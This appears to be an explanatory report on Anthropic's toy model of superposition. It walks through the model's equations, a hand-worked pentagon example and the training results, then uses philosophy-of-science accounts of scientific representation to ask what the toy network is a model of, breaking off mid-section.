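# What the toy model of superposition represents

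## What is the toy model of superposition, and what does it mean to ask what a model represents?

The toy model of superposition is a family of very small neural networks that can store more separate properties of their input than they have dimensions to store them in. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard trained these networks on artificial data to study a difficulty in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Researchers have since applied the findings to vastly larger language models. Whether this is justified depends partly on what the toy model represents. Philosophers of science have asked the same question about models of ship hulls, atoms and economies, and have found that it involves several separate questions.

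### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and a neuron is one position in such a list. Interpreting a network would be fairly easy if every neuron stood for one recognisable property of the input. In an image classifier, for example, one neuron would respond only to dog snouts and another only to the colour red. Some neurons do behave this way, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated properties. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that respond to a single property seem to be rare in large language models.

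The superposition hypothesis is an explanation of these mixed neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. According to the hypothesis, a network encodes more features than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the feature directions must overlap and cannot each have their own axis. Each neuron is one axis, so its value depends on many features.

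Mathematics gives the idea some credibility. The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains, so there is plenty of room. If only a few features are active on any one input, a technique called compressed sensing can also recover them exactly from the squeezed-down vector, and the number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. The cost of the overlap is interference: one active feature makes others look slightly active. Sparsity, the rarity with which any given feature is active, keeps that cost down. (Compressed sensing relies on much more powerful procedures than a single layer of a network, so the theorem shows that the information is there and leaves open whether a network can get at it.)

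None of this establishes that language models work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with no more features than neurons, so the presence of such neurons is only weak evidence of superposition.

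*Representational Capacity* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its argument rests on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a network's activity down into a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers have used them to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model with far fewer dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. The geometry is right, but the conclusion follows only if the network itself uses the extracted directions as features. Levine asks whether a sparse autoencoder recovers such features or merely imposes new coordinates that make the activity easier to describe. Barez and colleagues add that such methods find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Their caution seems better supported than the paper's conclusion.

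### The network and its data

Because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, Elhage and colleagues invented data whose features they knew in advance. They built in three assumptions. First, features are sparse. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. Second, there are more useful features than neurons. Third, features differ in importance. A detector for floppy ears helps a great deal in telling dog breeds apart, while another detector might hardly help.

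Each input is a vector x with n entries, and each entry is one feature. An entry xᵢ is zero with probability S, and otherwise it takes a value drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. (The choice of a uniform distribution is arbitrary, as the paper concedes.) In the basic set-up the entries are independent of one another. The network then computes:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

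The matrix W compresses the n features into a hidden vector h with m entries, where m is smaller than n. Its transpose Wᵀ expands h back to n entries, b adds a constant called a bias to each, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Elhage and colleagues call this the ReLU output model, and this report calls it the toy network. The network encodes feature i along the direction of the column Wᵢ. The feature is encoded if the column's length is near 1 and lost if it is near 0.

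Training adjusts W and b so that the output x′ resembles the input x. The quantity to minimise is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison the group also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU: x′ = WᵀWx + b. Its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

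The left term shrinks as the network encodes more features, and the right term, interference, grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In the linear model, interference always adds at least as much to the loss as encoding an extra feature removes, so training keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

The ReLU changes this balance. When a single feature i is active at value 1, the interference on another feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². If the dot product is negative and the bias is zero, this term is zero, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss.

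### A pentagon worked by hand

In a small example, a model represents five equally important features in two dimensions, with every bias set to zero. The five feature directions are unit vectors that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbouring corners are 144° apart, so their dot product is −0.809.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, so the network returns the right value for feature 1, 0.309 instead of 0 for each of its two neighbours, and 0 for the other two features. The squared error is 2 × 0.309², or about 0.19, compared with 1.5 without the ReLU.

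A network could instead dedicate its two dimensions to two of the five features and drop the other three. When one feature is active, the error is 0 if that feature was kept and 1 if it was dropped, so the average error is 0.6. The pentagon's average error is lower than this with the ReLU but higher without it.

Inputs with several active features are less kind to the pentagon:

| Features active at value 1 | Outputs for features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
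|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

When only features 1 and 3 are active, the output for feature 2 is more than three times as large as the output for either active feature. When all five are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero for every feature, while the network with two dedicated dimensions would still get two features right and have an error of only 3. So the pentagon is a good arrangement only if such inputs are rare. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon by training at settings that included S = 0.95. At that setting, about 77% of inputs contain no active feature, about 20% contain exactly one, and only about 2% contain more.

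The trained pentagons differ slightly from this idealised one. Training gives them a small negative bias, which removes some of the false readings, and the directions change length to compensate.

Elhage and colleagues also define a number, the dimensionality of a feature, that measures how much of a dimension the feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. In the pentagon, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4. Five features at 0.4 add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

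### What training produces

Superposition appears as sparsity rises. One experiment used five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When trained on dense data (S = 0), the network encoded the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At S = 0.8 it encoded four features in two antipodal pairs, meaning the two directions in each pair are exact opposites. At S = 0.9 it encoded all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions went through a similar progression, starting with the less important features. The linear model represented only the m most important features at every sparsity level.

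The transitions seem to be sharp. *Toy Models of Superposition* isolates them in a model with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The single row of W has three natural settings: [1, 0] keeps only the first feature, [0, 1] keeps only the second, and [1, −1] puts both into superposition but loses inputs in which both are equally active. A formula gives the loss for each option, and the best option changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. Trained networks showed much the same pattern.

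Outside researchers added some qualifications in comments published with the paper. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that one of the transitions is continuous and that the two features can also be arranged to point the same way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the boundaries look quite different when other activation functions replace the ReLU. Both nevertheless reproduced the core results, as did two researchers at OpenAI, so the findings about the toy network itself are well supported.

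The geometry was less expected. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, feature dimensionalities cluster at a few fractions: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electric charges on a sphere would spread out to minimise their energy. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) narrows the finding, placing antipodal pairs and regular shapes in the regime where the numbers of active features and hidden dimensions are both small. Independence between features also matters, because interference between correlated features can reinforce the signal as well as corrupt it, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes.

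The results so far concern only how the network stores features. Strictly speaking, the basic toy network has no polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has no preferred axes. If the hidden vector is rotated and W is adjusted to match, the network behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues therefore built variants with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well. In one, the network has to compute the absolute value of each feature, with features ranging from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can do this for one feature without superposition, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. The group trained such networks with 100 features and 40 neurons. On dense data, each neuron handled a single feature. As sparsity rose, a few neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did, while the network still computed a useful approximation of the absolute values. So superposition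 in these networks is compatible with at least one simple kind of computation.

### From encoding to representing

"Model" and "represent" each have two meanings here. In machine learning, a model is any trained network, including both the toy network and Claude. In the philosophy of science, a model is something that scientists study in place of something else, such as a miniature ship in a tank. "Represent" can mean what a network does with features or how a scientific model relates to whatever it is about. Elhage and colleagues write that networks "represent" features, whereas Barez and colleagues use "encode" when they state the superposition hypothesis. It helps to use "encode" for what networks do with features and keep "represent" for scientific models. We can then check whether the toy network encodes feature 3 by computing the length of the column W₃, but we can't determine whether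 it represents a language model by inspecting W.

The philosophers Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), introduce this second relation with a shipbuilder who has to fit a new engine to an ocean liner, the SS Monterey. To find out how powerful the engine must be, the shipbuilder makes a small copy of the hull, tows it through a tank and measures the water's resistance. The small hull is the model, and the liner is its target, the system that the model is about. A target can be a particular thing, like this ship, or a type of thing, like all ships of a certain design or all hydrogen atoms.

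A shipbuilder tows a small model hull to learn about the full-size liner. Turning a fact about the hull into a claim about the liner takes additional knowledge, because resistance does not simply scale up with length. Philosophers call studying a model in order to form claims about its target "surrogative reasoning", a term that goes back to Chris Swoyer. This kind of reasoning separates models from mere names, since we can't learn about atoms by studying the word "atom", even though it stands for them.

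Nguyen and Frigg then separate two questions that are easy to confuse. The Semantic Question is what makes a model represent its target, and the Accuracy Question is what makes that representation accurate. Suppose the shipbuilder has no plans of the liner, has never seen it, and uses an empty barrel as a model. When the liner comes into view, the barrel turns out to have entirely the wrong shape. The barrel is still a model of the ship, because otherwise it could not be a bad model of the ship. Similarly, Ptolemy's model represents the solar system even though it gets the orbits wrong.

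The Semantic Question comes first because calling a model inaccurate assumes that it has a target and that we have some idea what the target is. An answer to the Semantic Question must also allow for misrepresentation. An account that implied the barrel does not represent the ship because their shapes differ would mistake a bad representation for no representation at all. Some models also have no target in the world. A naval architect may make a model of a ship that is never built, and then there is no ship against which to judge the model's accuracy.

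Accuracy comes in degrees and depends on the model's purpose. Ptolemy's model gives the positions of the planets in the night sky reasonably well, and navigators can still use it, but it doesn't correctly explain why the planets appear where they do. An error of five millimetres is very small for an architectural model but far too large for a model of a molecule.

*Scientific Representation* came out in August 2022, a month before the toy network, so Nguyen and Frigg did not apply the distinction to that network themselves. Still, it fits the case closely. Suppose somebody showed that the features of a certain language model never form pentagons. This would count against the accuracy of the toy network only if the toy network represents that language model, or a type to which the model belongs, and only if the geometry is among the things it represents. If the toy network has no target beyond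 itself, the discovery would be informative about language models but would not count against the toy network.

Researchers are certainly using the toy network for surrogative reasoning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy networks with triggering the effort to decode superposition in language models. Checking the toy network's accuracy directly is harder. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that researchers can measure superposition exactly in the toy network but not in real networks, because the measurement requires knowing the true features. This makes the Accuracy Question harder to answer, but it need not prevent us from answering the Semantic Question, since the barrel was a model of the liner before the shipbuilder had seen the liner's shape. However, the shipbuilder had one particular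 ship in mind from the start, and it takes some work to find out whether Elhage and colleagues had an equally specific target in mind for the toy network.

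## What do its makers say it is about?

Elhage and colleagues say what the toy network is a model of only in scattered remarks, made while justifying an equation or summing up a result. These remarks point to at least five different targets. Elhage and colleagues don't separate the five themselves, so the sorting below is an interpretation.

| Candidate target | Their words | Parts of the paper that depend on it | What does the representing |
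|---|---|---|---|
| Real networks | "useful proxies" | The comparison with observed neurons; the advice on interpretability and safety | The whole network |
| An imagined larger network without interference | "idealized, disentangled larger model" | The experimental set-up; the working definition of a feature | The input, and in one variant also the output |
| Neural networks as a kind | "in at least some regimes" | The claim to have demonstrated superposition | The whole network, as a member of the kind |
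| The true features of a task | "true underlying features of our task" | The assumptions about sparsity, number and importance | The input only |
| The toys themselves | "surprisingly interesting in their own right" | Much of the work on geometry and training | The whole network, with no target beyond itself |

The five comments don't contradict each other, because a model can have several targets and its parts can have different targets. But evidence about one target may be irrelevant to another.

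### Real networks, and which parts of them

Towards the end of the paper, Elhage and colleagues say toy models are worth studying because they are useful proxies for the superposition the researchers suspect in real networks. Their practical motive is to be able to show that an AI system will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. A promising approach would be to list every feature in the network, but superposition makes the features hard to find. Studying a network with five features only helps with this if we can learn something from it about the networks people actually use.

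The paper's examples of real networks come from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Elhage and colleagues compare different versions of the toy model to different parts of these networks. The basic version's hidden layer has no preferred axes, so they compare it to word embeddings (the vectors a language model assigns to words) and to the residual stream (the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to). They say they are perhaps more interested in layers that do have neurons, such as a transformer's MLP layers, and they built the variants with a ReLU on the hidden layer for those. The pentagons come from the basic version and the polysemantic neurons come from the variants, so the two results concern different parts of a language model.

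Elhage and colleagues include the ReLU at the output because a real network applies an activation function when it uses its features to compute something. On this reading, the hidden vector h stands for the activity of one layer, and the final ReLU stands for a step in a later layer.

Some later changes to the toy network make sense only if it is meant to represent real networks. A revised version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues includes a comment by Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer, who were looking for ways to reduce superposition. One of their toy networks first compresses the sparse features into a smaller, non-sparse vector and uses that as the input. They meant this to be more accurate, since a real network doesn't receive each feature in its own input entry.

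### What the input stands for

Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that the networks we observe are noisy simulations of larger, sparser networks. For example, if a real network stores a thousand features in a hundred neurons, the imagined larger network gives each feature its own neuron and therefore has no interference. In the basic experiment, the input x represents the larger network's activations. The experiment tests whether a smaller vector can store them and a ReLU can recover them. In the experiment on absolute values, the input and output both represent layers of the larger network, while the hidden layer represents the smaller network that a researcher would see.

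When Elhage and colleagues define the data, they also use x to simulate the true features of a task. These features seem to be different from the activations of the imagined network, since a dog's head is a feature of a picture and an activation is a number inside a network. The activations might not match the features if the network had neurons for irrelevant properties or lacked a neuron for a relevant one.

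Their definition of a feature brings the two together. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions:

- A feature is any function of the input. This is too broad for them, because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat".
- A feature is a property that humans can understand. This would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a network discovers before any chemist does.
- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

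"Toy Models of Superposition" is written with the last definition of a feature in mind, although it calls that definition slightly circular and does not insist on it. Under that definition, the true features of a task are the properties that get their own neurons in large enough networks, so the two targets yield the same list of features.

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say they expect any given feature to get its own neuron in some sufficiently large network, provided features differ in importance. But they also think an arbitrarily large network can still have a large fraction of its features in superposition. So there may be no network of any size that is entirely free of interference, in which case the imagined network is an idealisation that real networks would not reach by growing.

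The difference matters when we want to check the data. We can look at how often a property occurs in images or text, and Elhage and colleagues argue for sparsity in this way. They note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of their own team, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). We can't measure anything in the imagined network. The data are also simpler than what Elhage and colleagues often picture, which is an infinite number of features with importance falling towards zero. They leave this aside because of the computation it would require.

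### A member of the kind

The toy network is itself a neural network. Elhage and colleagues rely on this when they infer that neural networks have, in at least some regimes, the properties they found in the toy network. The inference doesn't require the toy network to resemble a language model, because one network with superposition is enough to show that superposition is possible in neural networks.

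This supports what Elhage and colleagues regard as their main contribution to interpretability. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network, and the hypothesis would have been ruled out if networks had turned out to be incapable of it. In the revised version, they add that superposition in their toy models is the "ground truth" about the network, not just a convenient interpretation after the fact. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also credits the toy models with showing that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations.

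The demonstration is convincing, but it shows only that superposition can occur in some networks. Elhage and colleagues go slightly further when they call their set-up "relatively natural" and take the result to suggest that superposition may also occur in practice. How natural the set-up is depends on whether the synthetic data resemble the features of real tasks, so this further step relies on the input having a target of its own.

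### The toys as a subject, and a toy model of the toy model

Elhage and colleagues say that they began this work to understand interpretable neurons in larger networks, and then found the toys interesting in their own right. Their study of training is a good example. They followed the dimensionality of each feature, the share of a dimension it has to itself, in a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. The values didn't drift smoothly towards one half. Some features jumped suddenly from one value to another, and the loss dropped as they did so. This is a finding about the toy network whether or not anything similar happens elsewhere. (They do look beyond it, and suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps.)

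In one part of the paper, the target is clearly the toy network itself. Elhage and colleagues call their analysis of two features in one dimension a "toy model of the toy model". It involves no training, only a short list of possible weights and a formula for the loss of each. To check it, they trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and discarded the one with the highest loss.

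Suppose both features are equally important, all biases are zero, and each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. The weights [1, 0] lose the second feature, so the expected loss is the average of x₂², which is p/3. The weights [1, −1] cause an error only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss over both outputs is p²/3.

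| Weights | Expected loss | Dense data (p = 1) | Sparse data (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | p/3 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| [1, −1] | p²/3 | 0.333 | 0.003 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2] | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.083 | 0.031 |

The original list omitted the weights in the last row, which are McGrath's arrangement, with both features pointing the same way. They have a lower loss than [1, −1] whenever p is greater than 4/7. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution when features are uncorrelated. But a bias can set the output for the lost feature to that feature's average value. The weights [1, 0] then also have a loss of p/3 − p²/4, so McGrath's arrangement is no longer better than [1, 0].

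Both of Nguyen and Frigg's questions are easy to answer here. The list of weights represents the toy network because Elhage and colleagues introduce it for that purpose and compare the two directly. Anyone can check its accuracy by training some toy networks. Nobody can yet check the toy network against a language model in this way, because the language model's true features are unknown.

### What they expected to carry over

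Elhage and colleagues say that it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks. They guess that superposition itself probably does, along with the division into neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. In a network with superposition, each output depends a little on many inputs, so an attacker can disturb one output by nudging many inputs at once. As superposition formed, the toy network became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks. They hesitate to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

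Its makers are much less sure about the geometry and the training dynamics. They think there is a good chance that the regular shapes are at least partly peculiar to the toy network, and say the shapes seem "too elegant to be true". Their open questions include how realistic the toy models are and how anyone could tell.

Their best validation, they say, is that the toys agree with what researchers have seen in real networks. They offer four observations:

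- Polysemantic neurons exist in many real networks, and they also form in the "third model".
- Real layers often contain a mixture of polysemantic neurons and cleanly interpretable ones, and so does the third model.
- In InceptionV1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons. Later layers detect more complex things, which are presumably rarer, and the toys become more polysemantic as features become sparser.
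- Neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. If this layer tells apart different meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, its features would be very sparse.

The third model appears to be the variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, after the linear model and the basic toy network. So half of the validation concerns a different network from the one that produced the pentagons. The superposition hypothesis was also meant to explain why polysemantic neurons exist, so it would be odd if the toy models failed to produce them. The observation about InceptionV1 is a better test because it concerns a trend. But it assumes that features become sparser in later layers, which Elhage and colleagues support with a plausible example (floppy ears are rarer than edges) but no measurement. The observation about transformers similarly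 depends on a guess about what the first layer does.

"Toy Models of Superposition" elsewhere mentions a resemblance to language models that seems more telling. In the network that computes absolute values, many neurons have a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others, so they would look interpretable to someone who examined only their strongest activations. Researchers had already found neurons like this in language models, and nobody designed the toy model to produce them. Elhage and colleagues claim only that the match is suggestive.

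The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a result by Liu and colleagues, who used a toy model to predict that loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, then compared this prediction with measurements on open language models. The comparison treats every token as one feature. According to the survey, the fit supports an interpretation under that assumption, but doesn't make the derivation a theorem about trained networks.

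### The same network with a new purpose

Four months after the original paper, an overlapping team used the toy network for a different purpose, to study what happens inside a network when it memorises its training examples (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*). In a language model that can recite texts, the memorised passages would be ideal candidates for superposition, since no two occur at the same time. The model might instead dedicate one neuron to each passage, but this would be very wasteful.

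The equations are the same as before, but the data are different. Elhage and colleagues used an unlimited supply of fresh inputs, so there was nothing to memorise. Henighan and colleagues trained on a fixed set of T examples, mostly using models with two hidden dimensions. Each example had 10,000 features with S = 0.999, so about ten were active at a time. Two examples rarely share an active feature, so they are almost perpendicular. The input also represents something slightly different, because it now simulates the high-dimensional feature space in which Henighan and colleagues hypothesise that real networks operate.

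With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden vector h for each example, the vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network was representing whole examples as if they were features. With a very large training set, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely did not represent the rest. At intermediate sizes, the error on new data rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent.

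The new purpose also affects which errors matter. When Jermyn repeated the experiment, his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and nobody found out why. Henighan and colleagues replied that they were not very concerned, because they cared whether the transition exists, not where it falls. A fourfold discrepancy would be serious for someone predicting how much data a real network needs. Henighan and colleagues also deliberately gave up some realism. They note that separate matrices for compressing and expanding the input would probably be more faithful to most real networks, but they kept a single matrix and rescaled every input to length 1, which makes memorisation easier.

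The question about memorisation is easier to study in a real network, because we know the training examples even if we don't know the features. Chris Olah, who worked on both papers, tried this with a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. He adapted the measure of dimensionality to individual examples and found that a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. These tended to be strange-looking outliers, which the network may have memorised. He describes the result as far from conclusive. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account of memorisation generalises to real networks.

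Other researchers have used the toy network for other purposes. *Emergent phases of superposition* gives every feature the same importance, which drops one of the three original assumptions about real features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The method should find one mechanism per feature, consisting of that feature's column of W with zeros everywhere else, so five features arranged in a pentagon should give five mechanisms. The test relies on knowing this answer in advance. The toy network's resemblance to language models matters only if researchers take success on it as evidence that the method will also work on language models.

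## Is it about one network, a class of networks, an imagined network, or only itself?

The five candidate targets of the toy network differ in kind. Real networks exist, but a network free of interference may not, and anyone who studies toy networks for their own sake needs no other target. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science at the University of Pennsylvania, classifies modelling by such differences. Nobody seems to have applied his scheme to the toy network in print, so where the network fits is a matter of interpretation.

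### Four kinds of modelling

In target-directed modelling, scientists study a model to learn about one particular thing. Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, mentions a working model of San Francisco Bay that the United States Army Corps of Engineers built to find out what damming the bay would do. Because the model is about that one bay, it fails if it gets the bay wrong.

Generalised modelling is about a phenomenon in general. In *Simulation and Similarity* (2013), Weisberg gives the example of modelling why sexual reproduction evolved. A biologist who does this wants to know about "sex itself" rather than about kangaroos or fungi in particular. Since sex itself doesn't exist apart from the organisms that reproduce sexually, Weisberg takes the target to be the features that all the instances share.

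In hypothetical modelling, the target doesn't exist. It may be something that could exist but happens not to, like a species with three sexes, or something the laws of physics rule out, like a perpetual motion machine. Biologists can use a model of a three-sex species to ask why there are usually two sexes.

Targetless modelling is the study of a model for its own sake. Weisberg's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Simple rules determine each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. People have studied the resulting patterns closely without supposing that the grid stands for anything.

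One model can fit more than one of these headings. The economist Thomas Schelling scattered dimes and nickels over a chessboard to stand for households from two racial groups. Each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be from its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. Each move can make other households dissatisfied, so they move too. In a computer version, households usually end up with about 70% of their neighbours from their own group. Weisberg uses this model to ask how a mixed city could become segregated even though nobody wants segregation, which is generalised modelling. He also compares its output with a census map of Philadelphia, which he calls target-directed modelling.

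### What the modeller has to decide

For Weisberg, a model consists of a structure and an interpretation. He calls the interpretation the modeller's construal, and it has four parts:

- In the assignment, the modeller maps parts of the target to parts of the model. An exponential curve could describe a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction, and nothing in the curve itself tells us which.
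- With the intended scope, the modeller decides which parts of the model to take seriously. Schelling's board has perfectly straight edges and no city does, so a sensible modeller would ignore the edges.
- Dynamical fidelity criteria set how close the model's output must come to what happens in the target.
- Representational fidelity criteria set how closely the model's inner workings must match the causes at work in the target.

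The assignment and scope determine the kind of modelling. If Weisberg assigns the squares of the board to addresses in Philadelphia, the modelling is target-directed. If he assigns them to addresses in cities generally, it is generalised, and if he assigns them to a city that could never exist, it is hypothetical. Someone who just enjoys watching the coins cluster makes no assignment.

The modeller chooses a question separately from a target. Weisberg (2015), replying to his critics in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, explains that the target determines which features can be compared, while the type of question determines how much each one counts. Someone who asks only how segregation could possibly arise gives no weight to whether the model has the right mechanism, and they can ask this about one city or about all cities.

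Elhage and colleagues supply part of a construal for the toy network. Their assignment makes the hidden vector h stand for the activity of one layer and the final ReLU for a step in a later layer, but their scope is less clear. When they call the regular shapes "too elegant to be true", they may mean that the shapes, like the edges of Schelling's board, weren't meant to represent anything. Or they may mean that the toy network does represent language models as having such shapes, and is probably wrong. Both readings fit what they wrote, but only on the second would finding a language model without pentagons confirm an error in the toy network.

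The clearest fidelity criterion comes from the later work on memorisation, in which Henighan and colleagues cared whether a transition exists, not where it occurs. This is a loose form of what Weisberg calls a dynamical fidelity criterion, though they didn't use his term.

### Cutting a target out of a language model

Even a modeller who has one particular language model in mind has to construct a target. Any real thing has far more properties than a model could represent, so Weisberg holds that scientists compare models with target systems, which are abstractions over the real thing. He reports a proposal by the philosopher Alkistis Elliott-Graves that modellers construct a target in two steps. They first partition the phenomenon into sets of features, guided by what is useful for their question. They then abstract, leaving out whatever they can without distorting the rest.

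Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 2,000-neuron layer of a particular language model contains superposition, and runs the model on a million tokens of English news. The run produces two billion activation values. It also takes time, heats up some chips and processes the tokens in a certain order, but the researcher ignores all this and keeps only the activation values, which form a cloud of a million points in a 2,000-dimensional space.

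Leaving out the heat is harmless, and leaving out the order of the tokens probably is too, because the toy network treats each input separately. But some omissions would distort the target. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens and the layer encodes them in opposite directions, so they interfere only when both are active. This happens on about 100 of the million tokens if the features are independent, but on 10,000 if they always occur together. A target that includes how often each feature is active, but not which features are active together, could therefore be wrong about how often they interfere by a factor of 100.

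The target also depends on the choice of text. A feature for legal Latin might be active on one token in 100,000 in news articles but one in 100 in court rulings. In the toy network's terms, its sparsity S would be 0.99999 in the first target and 0.99 in the second, even though the layer and its weights are the same. To specify a target, a researcher therefore has to name the text as well as the model and layer.

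The researcher also needs to redescribe the cloud in terms of features before comparing it with the toy network, because the network has features and the cloud has only points. In *Models without a Target*, Cassini (2018) objects to Weisberg that abstraction can't be the first step, because nobody can pick out the important properties without a problem to solve. In his example, a farmer near a spreading desert cares about which direction it is spreading, so that property belongs in the farmer's target, while a model built for another purpose might omit it. Similarly, a researcher who wants to count features needs a different target from one who wants to know whether interference makes the model give wrong answers. The second target would have to include later layers.

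In a review of *Simulation and Similarity*, Andreas Koch goes further and argues that if modellers choose the elements and boundaries of the target, the target is itself a model they made. This seems too strong for the cloud of points, because the researcher chose the layer and the text but not the two billion values. Koch's objection is stronger against a list of features, since two methods could extract different lists from the same cloud.

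### No particular network

Target-directed modelling is the easiest of the four kinds to rule out for the original paper. Elhage and colleagues discuss one particular network, the image classifier InceptionV1, but they use it to check a trend in the share of polysemantic neurons. They did not choose the toy network's sparsity or its number of features and dimensions to match any of InceptionV1's layers. They also mention transformers, but these are a type of network rather than a particular one. If InceptionV1 had turned out to have no superposition, they would have lost some supporting evidence, but the toy network could still have modelled other networks.

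Somebody else could use the toy model in a target-directed way by taking the layer from the example above, estimating the sparsity and importance of its features, and training a toy network with those values to predict which features the layer drops. Schelling's segregation model could likewise be applied to Philadelphia, though he did not have that city in mind.

### A class that needs a boundary

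The generalised reading fits most of what Elhage and colleagues write. They draw conclusions about neural networks, and they don't say which ones. This is normal in science. Cassini points out that when Watson and Crick built their model of DNA from cardboard and wire, they meant it to show the structure of all DNA molecules, whereas a map of Mars is about Mars alone. But it is fairly clear what counts as a DNA molecule. The toy network's class could have several boundaries, and they lead to different results:

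| Proposed class | Can we tell which networks belong? | Does the toy network belong? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks with a ReLU | Yes | Yes | Many have no superposition, including toy networks trained on dense data |
| All networks whose data have more sparse features than the network has dimensions | Only if we know the features | Yes | The linear model belongs too, and it has no superposition |
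| All trained transformers | Yes | No | One toy network can't show what is possible within this class |

The first class also leaves out many language models, which use smoother activation functions than the ReLU. The third class contains the networks that people most want to understand. But the toy network isn't a transformer, so Elhage and colleagues couldn't use it to prove that superposition is possible in that class.

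The linear model has no way to remove interference, so we could repair the second class by adding the condition that something in the network filters out small false readings, as the ReLU does. This seems to be the best boundary of the three, because it contains only the conditions that made the difference in the experiments. However, we can't look up whether a language model's features are sparse and outnumber its dimensions, the way we can look up whether it is a transformer. A claim about the whole class would apply to that model only if somebody first showed that it belongs.

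A second problem with the generalised reading is that "general" has two meanings. Elliott-Graves, in *What are General Models About?*, separates them by comparing Schelling's model with a model from ecology, in which a population of size N grows at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

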